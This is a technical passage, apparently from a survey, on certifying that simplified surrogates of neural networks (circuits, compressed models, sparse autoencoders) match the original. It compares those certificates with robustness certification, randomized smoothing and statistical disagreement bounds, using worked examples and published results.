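All of the certified circuits stay within tolerance because the algorithm rejects any removal it can't prove safe. The low rates for the sample-based circuits are more informative. Most of these circuits matched the network on the images used to find them but fell outside the tolerance after changes to those images that were too small to see. The certified circuits avoid this with only one to three extra components on average, but each takes between 3 and 50 minutes to compute instead of less than a second.

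The certified circuit grows with the size of the ball. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel on MNIST, the certified circuits kept about 29 components. That is most of the network, so the certificate gives little information about which parts matter.

In the three classification tasks, the tolerance applies only to the logit of the correct class, so no margin is large enough to guarantee that the circuit and the full network predict the same class. With a tolerance of 2, a circuit could output (10, 0) where the full network outputs (9, 12). The first logit, which is for the correct class, differs by 1, but the full network predicts the second class.

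Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter condition on MNIST that keeps every logit within 4.0. This is an ordinary error bound with ε = 4, so the prediction cannot change if the margin is above 8 at every point in the ball. That is demanding, since with two classes a margin of 8 corresponds to a confidence of 99.97%. The circuits that met the condition kept 28 components on average.

A third condition, which deals with the prediction more directly, requires the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. The circuits certified under it needed only 12 components. The two conditions allow different amounts of error, so their circuit sizes aren't directly comparable, but the result is consistent with the general advantage of bounding differences between logits. The test covered only the original runner-up, so a third class could still overtake both. Certifying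 the prediction would require the same check for each of the other nine digits.

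## How coverage compares with robustness certification

A network's logits can change because the input changes or because a surrogate replaces the network. Robustness certification tries to prove that no small perturbation of an image can change its label. It has standard benchmarks and many published results, so it is an obvious comparison for a coverage figure. Both kinds of certificate rest on the same inequality, but their percentages measure different things and must be converted before they can be compared.

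### One inequality for two kinds of change

The earlier test on the length of the error vector, margin > √2 η, works whatever moves the logits. For a surrogate, η bounds the error. For an input perturbed by a distance r, η is L·r, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so the label stays the same if

margin > √2·L·r.

Dividing the margin by √2·L gives the certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation can change the label.

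Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the condition in this form in 2018 and built a training method on it. Lipschitz-margin training estimates L at each step, adds √2·L·c to every logit except the correct class's, and then computes the usual loss. The constant c is the target radius for certification. The network can reach a low loss only if the correct class leads by more than √2·L·c, so training favours large margins and a small L. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant output, which no perturbation can change but is useless for classification.

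The factor of √2 comes from using Euclidean distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also state the certificate for other distances. One common choice limits the change to each pixel value separately. If r is that limit and L bounds how far any single logit can move per unit of change, the condition becomes margin > 2·L·r, which is the 2ε test with ε = L·r.

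Bounding differences between logits also helps in robustness certification. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) bounds a separate Lipschitz constant Lᵢⱼ for the difference between each pair of logits. The certified radius is then the smallest value of (zᵢ − zⱼ)/Lᵢⱼ over all rivals j, where z denotes the logits and i is the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave a simpler version for networks that end in a linear layer. If wᵢ is the row of weights for class i and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant M, then Lᵢⱼ can be M·‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. Two classes with similar rows need only a small gap between their logits, because a perturbation moves both logits by nearly the same amount.

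### Where the two certificates differ

| | Robustness certificate | Surrogate certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | The function |
| Size of the change | r, which the analyst chooses | ε, which follows from the surrogate and the proof |
| Margin measured | The certified network's own | The surrogate's |
| What one passing input covers | All inputs within r of x, for one network | One input, for all networks within ε of the surrogate |
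| Training | Usually aimed at passing the test | Usually not |
| Usual headline figure | Share certified and correct | Share certified |

Researchers fix the radius r in advance so that they can compare networks, but they don't fix ε, which depends on how much the surrogate leaves out and how tight the proof is. Anyone can reduce ε by simplifying less. A coverage of 95% may reflect a good proof or a surrogate that is barely simpler than the original network, so a coverage figure needs to come with a description of the surrogate.

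A robustness certificate holds the network fixed and covers infinitely many inputs, but it no longer applies if the network's weights change. A surrogate certificate holds the input fixed and covers every function that satisfies the error bound, whether or not anyone has trained it. It doesn't cover a neighbouring input unless that input passes too.

### Converting one figure into the other

Certified accuracy counts an input only if the network classifies it correctly, so it can't exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. Coverage also counts wrong answers, and it can't exceed the agreement rate. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate at an input the network confidently misclassifies only guarantees that the network stays wrong nearby.

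Dropping the wrong answers from coverage makes it comparable with certified accuracy. In the earlier invented example, this lowers coverage from 87% to 83%. Alternatively, one can compare the original coverage with the share of inputs that have a robustness certificate, whether the prediction is right or wrong. That share is at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the error rate. With a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2%, it is between 73.2% and 88.2%.

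The thresholds also have to match. The two tests require the same margin when 2ε = √2·L·r, or ε = L·r/√2. For example, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.2 to be certified at the common benchmark radius of 36/255, about 0.14. If the same network were used as a surrogate with a proved ε of 0.1, it would also need a margin of 0.2, so the same inputs would pass. An ε of 0.5 would require the same margin as a radius of 0.71, five times the benchmark.

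### The best certified accuracies

Image benchmarks scale each colour value to lie between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 3,072 colour values. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or every value to change by about 0.65 of a step at once. A per-pixel radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by 8 steps, which gives a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74.

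*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest accuracies for Euclidean perturbations among networks with a built-in limit on L. Its network multiplies by orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and shifts parts of the image representation sideways instead of using convolutions. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some entries. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so L is at most 1.

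The main approach for per-pixel perturbations is to train on guaranteed bounds from bound propagation. The per-pixel figures below are the highest from the experiments in *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025). Its method, CACTUS, also prepares a network for compression.

| Images | Perturbation and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
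| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | LipNeXt |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | LipNeXt with generated training images |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | LipNeXt with generated training images |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters |
| CIFAR-10 | Per pixel, 2/255 | 79.3% | 64.7% | CACTUS, 70% of weights pruned |
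| CIFAR-10 | Per pixel, 8/255 | 53.5% | 36.3% | CACTUS |

Certified accuracy under Euclidean perturbations has risen steadily. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, a leading design from 2021 reached 61.4%, compared with 73.2% for LipNeXt. Adding training images from a generative model raises certified accuracy further, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 percentage points.

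The ranking of the networks depends on the radius. When trained without generated images, AOL, a 2022 network, has a higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at radius 108/255 (49.0%, against at most 45.9%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks trained for different radii, and clean accuracy is 16 points lower for the one trained for the larger radius.

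Newer per-pixel methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images that fool it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a teacher network, trained only adversarially, and trains the certifiable network to imitate the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the certifiable network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. In a like-for-like comparison, imitating probabilities raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over imitating features.

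These training methods use plain interval arithmetic even though tighter bounds exist. Tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise, and networks trained with them have lower certified accuracy. Tighter bounds are therefore not always better for training, though they are still better for checking the finished network.

One can convert between the two kinds of radius, but the converted guarantee is weaker. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean certificate at 108/255 guarantees stability against per-pixel changes of up to 1.95/255. LipNeXt's 55.8% is therefore also a per-pixel result at nearly 2/255, where CACTUS certifies 64.7% directly. On ImageNet images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, even a Euclidean radius of 1 covers changes of only about 0.66/255 in every colour value.

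### Randomized smoothing

The table leaves out randomized smoothing because its guarantees hold only with a stated probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks as the best approaches to Euclidean perturbations, and says that converting smoothing's Euclidean guarantees can also give state-of-the-art per-pixel guarantees.

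Smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and outputs the class with the most votes. If that class's true share of the votes, p, is more than half, the output can't change within a radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of the input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.21.

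This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues show that applying Φ⁻¹ to each class's share of the votes gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however erratic the underlying network is. Smoothing therefore works on networks that are too large or irregular for other methods. But nobody can compute p exactly, and a reliable estimate may take 100,000 runs of the network per image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of about 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph.

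The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the underlying network. Certifying the predictions of an existing network, run once on a clean input, requires showing separately that the network agrees with the vote.

### Networks not trained for certification

Ordinary networks do very badly on these tests. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the usual way and could certify a median radius of only 0.012. The smallest label-changing perturbations that an attack could find had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times the certified radius.

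Most of this gap came from a loose bound on L, which was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find anywhere in the network. Lipschitz-margin training made the network smoother and tightened the bound to 1.4 times the steepest slope found. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, within a factor of 1.7 of the smallest perturbation the attack found.

A large margin doesn't make an ordinary network's prediction robust if its logits change quickly. On one CIFAR-10 image from Brau and colleagues, a standard network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 100. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. According to Fazlyab and colleagues, standard training allows this because it rewards a large margin but not a long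 distance between the input and the nearest point where the prediction changes.

Adversarial training makes successful attacks much harder to find, but De Palma notes that verifiers still can't certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time.

For surrogate certification, however, the ordinary network may be easier. If each of these two networks is a surrogate for some other network, the ordinary network's margin of 10.2 allows any ε below 5.1, while the other's margin of 0.34 allows only an ε below 0.17. A network that fails every robustness test can therefore still have high coverage, provided someone can prove a small enough ε. Steep logits matter here only if they make ε larger.

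### Would similar training raise a surrogate's coverage?

Training for larger margins raises coverage only if ε grows more slowly than the margins do, so merely scaling up the logits doesn't help.

Smaller Lipschitz constants can reduce ε, because they limit how much later layers magnify an error. Suppose the surrogate's version of layer l gives an output within δₗ of the original layer's whenever both receive the same input, and let Lₗ be the original layer's Lipschitz constant. The distance dₗ between the two networks' activations after that layer then satisfies

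dₗ ≤ Lₗ·dₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

In a 32-layer network with δ = 0.001 at each layer, the final distance is at most 0.032 if every Lₗ is 1, and a margin above 0.045 is enough. If every Lₗ is 1.5, the bound on the final distance is about 860 and the required margin is over 1,200, so the test would certify nothing, even though the true error may be far smaller than the bound.

A small Lipschitz constant for the whole network doesn't guarantee that errors introduced between layers stay small. If one layer shrinks distances by a factor of 100 and a later layer expands them by the same factor, the two together have a constant of 1, but an error introduced between them grows by a factor of 100. LipNeXt and similar designs avoid this because they limit each layer's Lipschitz constant separately.

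This argument makes it plausible that certified training would raise coverage, but networks with small constants also tend to have small margins, so it may not. The closest experimental evidence comes from Xu and Singh, who trained networks to remain certifiably robust after compression. At each training step, their method, CACTUS, averages the loss over the full network and a compressed copy. For pruning, the copy has 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights removed. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS looks for the small change to the weights that increases the loss most, and trains the network to withstand it.

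Xu and Singh compared this with SABR, a strong robust-training method that does not account for compression. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a per-pixel radius of 8/255.

| Number format | SABR, clean | SABR, certified | CACTUS, clean | CACTUS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 52.4% | 35.1% | 51.3% | 32.7% |
| 16-bit | 45.4% | 12.1% | 48.2% | 31.9% |
| 8-bit | 42.2% | 1.1% | 49.4% | 28.8% |

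The network that SABR trained to withstand changes to its input did not withstand changes to its weights, so the first kind of robustness evidently doesn't guarantee the second. The drop at 16 bits is surprisingly large, though, because conversion to 16 bits normally moves logits very little. The particular quantization procedure may account for part of the drop.

A verifier analysed each compressed network without reference to the original, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the two agree. The clean accuracies do give a ceiling on coverage. At 8 bits, SABR's accuracy fell by 10.2 points, so the prediction must have changed on at least 10.2% of the images and coverage can't exceed 89.8%. CACTUS's accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which puts its ceiling at 98.1%. The comparison favours training for compression, but actual coverage could be far below either ceiling.

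Training CACTUS to tolerate larger weight changes reduced the loss of certified accuracy at 8 bits but lowered accuracy at full precision. The network in the table was trained with weight changes of up to 0.25. With a limit of 0.1, certified accuracy was higher at full precision, at 36.3%, but fell to 16.7% at 8 bits. With a limit of 0.5, it fell only from 28.5% to 27.9%.

Tolerance of one form of compression also carries over only partly to another. When Xu and Singh trained a network for pruning and then quantized it to 8 bits, certified accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.6%. This is much better than SABR's collapse but worse than the result of training for quantization. It is therefore better to train a network with the kind of surrogate one intends to use.

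All of these methods assume that one is free to train the network. They can't be used to understand or certify an existing model, because retraining would produce a different one.

### Certifying both changes at once

A single margin can cover a change of function and a change of input together. Suppose that, on every input within a distance r of x, each surrogate logit is within ε of the true one, and that the surrogate has Lipschitz constant L there. If the surrogate's margin at x satisfies

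margin > 2ε + √2·L·r,

the true network predicts the surrogate's top class at x and at every other input within r of it. The proof applies the two tests in turn:

1. Let i be the surrogate's top class at x, j any other class, and x′ any input within r of x.
2. Moving from x to x′ reduces the surrogate's lead for i over j by at most √2·L·r.
3. The surrogate's lead for i at x′ is therefore still greater than 2ε.
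4. Since the error bound holds at x′, the 2ε test shows that the true network also predicts i there.

With a margin of 4, an ε of 0.5 and an L of 10, the error bound uses up 1 of the margin and leaves 3 for the perturbation, so the certificate holds for any r below 3/(√2 × 10), or about 0.21. This exceeds the benchmark radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which would need a margin of 3.0. A radius of 1, the larger benchmark for ImageNet, would need a margin of 15.1. An exact surrogate would give a radius of 0.28, so the approximation reduces the radius by a quarter.

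On a labelled test set, the true network's certified accuracy is at least the share of inputs that meet the condition and that the surrogate classifies correctly. Computing this share requires running only the surrogate.

The condition doesn't involve the true network's Lipschitz constant, which may be very large. For example, a true logit might equal the surrogate's plus a ripple, 0.5·sin(1000t), where t is one coordinate of the input. The ripple has slopes of up to 500, which would make any certificate based on the true network's Lipschitz constant nearly useless. But the ripple never moves the logit by more than 0.5, so an ε of 0.5 accounts for all of it.

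If the true network has a known and reasonably small constant L, we can use it in the same formula in place of the surrogate's, because the true margin at x is at least the surrogate's margin minus 2ε. Then ε only has to be valid at x, rather than on the whole ball as it must be with the surrogate's L.

This limits how close x can be to the edge of the domain. In the earlier two-class quadratic example, the surrogate's margin is 0.4x₁². On the disc of radius 1, the pairwise error bound is 0.1 and the margin's slope is at most 0.8, so the pairwise form of the condition is 0.4x₁² > 0.1 + 0.8r. At the point (0.9, 0) the margin is 0.324, which would allow a radius of 0.28. But the point is 0.1 from the edge of the disc, and the error bound is proved only on the disc, so the certified radius is 0.1. Repeating the calculation on a disc of radius 1.12 raises the error bound and the maximum slope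 but increases the certified radius to 0.22.

Applying the combined certificate to language models would be harder. Brau and colleagues explain that a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because it multiplies the input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Restricting inputs to a bounded domain makes the constant finite but not necessarily small, and they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Euclidean distance is also an awkward measure for text. They describe one alternative, which is to measure the certified radius in edits to the text.

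RRISE, a method by Park and colleagues, is similar to the combined certificate but statistical. Its true classifier is the vote in randomized smoothing, and its surrogate is a network that predicts the vote shares in a single run. The method uses held-out inputs to find an offset that, when subtracted from the surrogate's top share, q, usually gives a value below the true share. If q minus the offset is above one half, the surrogate and the vote agree on the class, and the vote doesn't change within a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(q − offset). On CIFAR-10, RRISE correctly classified and certified 70.3% of test images with a radius above zero, compared with 70.9% for randomized smoothing using 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

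Both figures are for a low confidence level, 75%. At that level, the RRISE guarantee allows the lower limit on the vote share to be wrong for up to a quarter of inputs, and these may be concentrated among the inputs that receive a certificate. If 80% of inputs receive one, up to 31% of those certificates could be wrong. Park and colleagues also tested levels of up to 99%. A higher level requires an offset at least as large, and a larger offset lowers the certified radii and can leave fewer inputs with a certificate.

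## Using measured error when no useful worst-case bound exists

For a deep network, the proved ε can exceed nearly every margin, and then the 2ε test certifies almost nothing. A report can either state the near-zero coverage or weaken the guarantee from "on every input in the domain" to "with a stated probability, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution". The weaker guarantee requires only running both networks on a sample of inputs. The measurement can be the average squared error, a quantile of the errors or the number of disagreements, and each supports a different statement.

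### From mean squared error to a disagreement rate

Surrogates often come with a mean squared error, because that is what the fitting procedure minimised. With e as the error vector, and for any positive number t,

P(the networks disagree) ≤ P(margin ≤ t) + 2E‖e‖²/t².

The proof splits the disagreements by the size of the surrogate's margin:

1. Disagreements at inputs with a margin of at most t can't be more common than such inputs are, which gives the term P(margin ≤ t).
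2. At any other disagreement, √2‖e‖ ≥ margin > t, by the inequality behind the Euclidean test, so ‖e‖² > t²/2.
3. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Setting a = t²/2 gives the term 2E‖e‖²/t².

With a mean squared error of 0.05 and t = 1, the error term is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%. If 8% of inputs have a margin of at most 1, the networks disagree on at most 18% of inputs. Raising t to 2 cuts the error term to 2.5% but increases the share of inputs with a margin of at most t. If that share is 12%, the total falls to 14.5%. The inequality holds for every t, so one can choose the t that gives the smallest total.

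The mean squared error in this formula is the sum of the squared errors over all the logits, but software usually reports the average per logit. An average of 0.05 across ten classes gives a sum of 0.5, which makes the bound at least 100% at t = 1. A share of variance explained also needs converting. If the logits have a total variance of 100 and the surrogate explains 95% of it, the mean squared error is 5, and t has to be 10 to bring the error term back to 10%.

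Markov's inequality gives a pessimistic bound because it allows for the worst possible distribution of errors. In the example, the worst distribution has an error vector of length 0.71 on a tenth of the inputs and no error on the rest. Errors are usually spread more evenly, so the same argument with fourth powers, which replaces the error term with 4E‖e‖⁴/t⁴, can give a tighter bound. If the errors on ten logits are independent and normally distributed, with equal variances totaling 0.05, the term falls from 10% to 1.2%.

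Kalita and Singh tested bounds of this type on slightly altered images. For each alteration, they used the image's margin and the measured movement of the logits on other images to bound the probability that the label would change. Labels changed in 5.4% of cases. Markov bounds averaged 48% when based on the mean movement and 39% when based on the mean square. A bound that used the whole distribution of movements, with an allowance for sampling error, averaged 27%, still five times the actual rate.

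Estimating E‖e‖² from a sample is also risky. An error of length 1,000 on one input in a million adds 1 to the mean squared error, and a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss it. If both networks can be run on a sample, it is usually better to count how often their predictions disagree. The mean-squared-error bound is more useful when the mean squared error can be calculated directly, as it can be in some cases where the inputs follow a known Gaussian distribution. The guarantee then holds for Gaussian inputs, which may not resemble real ones.

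### A threshold calibrated on held-out errors

The bound above gives one figure for the whole distribution. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out errors into guarantees without assuming how the errors are distributed, can give a rule for individual inputs. Kalita and Singh's version works as follows when we apply it to a network and its surrogate:

1. Choose an acceptable failure probability β and draw n fresh inputs. They need no labels.
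2. Run both networks on each input and record R = √2‖e‖, the margin that the Euclidean test would require.
3. Sort the n values and let q be the m-th smallest, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. If m is more than n, certify nothing.
4. Certify a new input if the surrogate's margin is greater than q.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and β = 5%, q is the 951st smallest value. "Certified" means something weaker here than in the 2ε test. The probability that a new input is certified and the two networks still predict differently on it is at most β.

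To see why, suppose a new input is certified and the predictions differ. Its margin is above q because it is certified, and at most its own R because the predictions differ, so its R is above q. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its R is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when it is ranked with the n calibration values. It exceeds q only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − m places, which has probability (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), and m is chosen to keep this probability at or below β. Ties only make exceeding q less likely. In the example, the probability is 50/1,001, just under 5%.

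A smaller β needs more calibration inputs. The minimum is 19 for β = 5%, 999 for 0.1% and 999,999 for one in a million. The probability that a new R exceeds q is also an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 1,000 inputs and β = 5%, the probability for a particular set is usually between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

Kalita and Singh used the rule to certify that a single classifier's label would stay the same under six mild changes to an image: a two-degree rotation, small changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their R was the largest value over the six changes. They did 84 runs with different networks, datasets and random seeds, each with 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images.

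| β | Images certified | Images certified whose label changed | Highest such share in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Violations were far rarer than β allows. One reason is that R measures how far the logits move, and most movements don't favour the runner-up. Coverage varied widely between settings. At β = 5%, the rule certified 1.2% of images for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, which also has ten classes but somewhat larger photographs. The transformers' margins were large compared with the movement of their logits.

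The 1.2% is an even poorer result than it looks, because the guarantee would hold even if every certified image changed label. The guarantee is only that at most 5% of all images are both certified and change label. As with RRISE, the failures may all fall among the certified inputs, so the failure rate among those inputs could be as high as β divided by the coverage, which is 7.9% for the transformers on STL-10. The theorem doesn't guarantee the much lower measured failure rates in the table.

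The proof uses only two logit vectors per input, so it applies unchanged when one vector comes from a network and the other from its surrogate. After calibration, only the surrogate has to run. The coverage figures don't carry over, because they depend on how large the surrogate's errors are compared with its margins.

With two networks, a less conservative choice of R is the surrogate's margin when the predictions differ and zero when they agree. The proof still works, because a certified input with differing predictions has an R equal to its margin, which is above q. If the networks disagree on 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs, then for β = 1%, q is the tenth-largest margin among those 30. For β = 5%, q is zero, and the rule certifies every input on which the surrogate has no tie.

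Certifying nearly every input is legitimate here only because the 5% allowance exceeds the roughly 3% of inputs on which the two networks disagree. A limit on failures among the certified inputs alone would be more informative. We can get one by fixing a margin threshold in advance, keeping only the sample inputs above it, and counting how often the networks disagree on those.

### Counting disagreements

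Counting disagreements between the network and the surrogate requires only each model's top prediction on a set of unlabelled inputs, without ε, margins or logits. The binomial calculation used for coverage converts the count into an upper limit on the disagreement rate. With 40 disagreements in 2,000 inputs, the measured rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 2.9% at 99% confidence. With no disagreements in 2,000 inputs, the limit at the same confidence is 0.23%.

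Counting disagreements in a sample can also supplement a proof that certifies only some inputs. If the 2ε test certifies 40% of inputs, disagreements can occur only among the other 60%, so the whole sample can come from those. An upper limit of 2.9% on the disagreement rate there means the networks disagree on at most about 1.7% of all inputs, ignoring sampling error in the 40% estimate.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) applied such a limit to quantized language models in *Bound to Disagree*. They trained DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, then stored the weights in fewer bits. The best 4-bit versions had a disagreement limit of about 2%. The limits were lowest at 8 bits, and quantizing everything to 2 bits badly damaged performance. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the limit varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 unlabelled inputs and improved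 little beyond that.

The calculation assumes that nobody looked at the results before deciding how many inputs to test. Someone who checks the count after every batch and stops at a favourable moment will report too low a limit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence limits that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. It covers experiments such as comparing a compressed model with the original. The method also lets the tester concentrate on suspected failures, then reweights the results to correct for this. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores reduced the resources needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30.

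Choosing the surrogate on the same sample causes a similar problem. Bazinet and colleagues correct for it with a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the surrogate. This penalty can make the bound much looser. In one experiment with GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, while the network's test loss was 0.010 and the loss had a maximum of 0.18.

### From agreement to accuracy

A limit on the surrogate's error and a limit on its disagreement with the true network together limit the true network's error. This idea grew out of generalization theory, which studies how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Many classical bounds limit the error on new data to the share of training examples on which the correct class leads by less than some margin γ, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as γ grows. For modern networks, this extra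 term is enormous. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated one such bound for a ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10 and got an upper limit on the error rate of about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

In 2018, Arora and colleagues replaced the size of the weights with a count of possible surrogates. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows. If a surrogate has d parameters and each can take r values, there are only r^d surrogates to consider. With N training examples and probability 1 − δ, no surrogate's true error exceeds its training error by more than

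√((d ln r + ln(1/δ))/(2N)).

For 1,000 parameters with 16 possible values each, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound on the gap between the surrogate's training error and its error on new examples is about 17 percentage points. By the 2ε test, the surrogate can be wrong on a training example only if the network's correct class leads by at most 2ε or doesn't lead at all. A network with wide margins on its training data therefore has a surrogate that is accurate on that data, and a surrogate with few parameters can't memorise much of it.

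Measured disagreement can extend this bound from the surrogate to the original network. Where the two networks agree, they are right or wrong together, so

true network's error ≤ surrogate's error + disagreement rate.

Bazinet and colleagues bounded both terms on the right. Their tightest results came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the labelled data, which left the rest for testing. They also tried a compressed surrogate, made of a partly trained network plus 30 to 40 bytes of adjustments. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

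| Network | Test error | Bound from random-subset surrogate | Bound from compressed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 35.1% |

The surrogate that gave the tightest bounds has the same architecture as the original, so it would be no easier to interpret. It qualifies as a surrogate only because its error is easy to bound. For the compressed surrogate on CIFAR-10, the bound on its own error was 20.2%, and disagreement with the original added 15 percentage points.

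Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use a surrogate that needs no training of its own. It takes the activations in the network's last hidden layer, finds the training examples with the most similar activations, and predicts their most common label. To test this nearest-neighbour rule fairly, they leave out a fifth of the training data and train a second network on the rest. Their bound on the final network's error then adds three measured quantities, each with an allowance for sampling error:

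- the error of the nearest-neighbour rule on the examples left out,
- its disagreement with the second network,
- the second network's disagreement with the final one.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they report 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2% for these quantities and a final bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. For a ResNet-18, the bound is 13.0%. This is lower than the 17.4% from Bazinet and colleagues, but it holds at 95% confidence instead of 99% and is for a slightly more accurate network. On CIFAR-100, the best bound is 44.6%, for a network with a test error of 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on the same images, the bound is 99.3%, which is almost uninformative.

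Someone with labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could count the ResNet-50's mistakes on them, which would give an upper bound of about 4.7% on its error. Adding a surrogate's error to its rate of disagreement with the network makes more sense when the only fresh data is unlabelled. The separate terms can also help locate a problem, since they indicate whether the surrogate is inaccurate or merely differs from the network.

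### A similar loss with different top tokens

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) applies the same kind of sum to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to interpret those features. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, while leaving the later layers unchanged, produces a surrogate for the original language model.

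The certificate bounds the original model's average loss, measured in bits per token. The bound is the sum of the surrogate's loss, the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, a penalty for texts that need features absent from a calibration set, and allowances for sampling error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the bound non-vacuous if it is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability, which is 17.0 bits for Llama-3-8B. In their tests, that model's loss is 5.3 bits.

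| Layer replaced | Surrogate's loss | Average change in loss | Certified limit on the original's loss | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | Above 26 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 67.0% |

At layer 4, no amount of data would bring the limit on average loss below 17.0. At layer 20, the certificate is non-vacuous, but the surrogate and the original choose different top tokens 64% of the time. Even at layer 30, no valid agreement certificate could cover more than 67% of tokens. A limit on average loss is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement rate when the top prediction matters.

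Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal present the certificate as a test of the autoencoder and point out that testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, 5.5 bits with the amount of data used for layer 30. Increasing the calibration set from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens lowered the layer-30 limit from 12.1 bits to 7.9. It also reduced the share of new texts that needed a feature missing from the set from a quarter to 0.3%. The advantage of later layers isn't universal, since the choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

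### Shifted, rare and adversarial inputs

All of these guarantees hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If the distribution shifts but no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common, the disagreement rate can rise at most tenfold, so a limit of 2.9% becomes 29%. Without some restriction on the shift, the old limit does not bound the disagreement rate on the new inputs.

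Kalita and Singh applied the threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones. The rule certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images, depending on the run, and none of the certified images changed label. The rule was conservative here, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. Under another shift, the errors could grow while the margins stay wide.

Measured error can miss failures on rare inputs even without a shift. Suppose a surrogate differs from a language model on every prompt that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000. A sample of 2,000 prompts would miss the phrase 98% of the time. If the networks agreed on the whole sample, the resulting limit of 0.23% on the disagreement rate would be correct, but it would not reveal the disagreement on that phrase. A proved ε whose domain includes such prompts would account for the error on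 them.

An attacker searches for inputs where the surrogate and the network disagree instead of drawing inputs at random, and a high margin offers little protection. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. In about 98% of pairs of attacked and clean images, the classifier was more confident on the attacked image. A surrogate that must match the network on inputs an attacker can choose needs an error bound proved over all those inputs, even if the bound certifies only a few of them.

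## Checking a certificate and finding its faults

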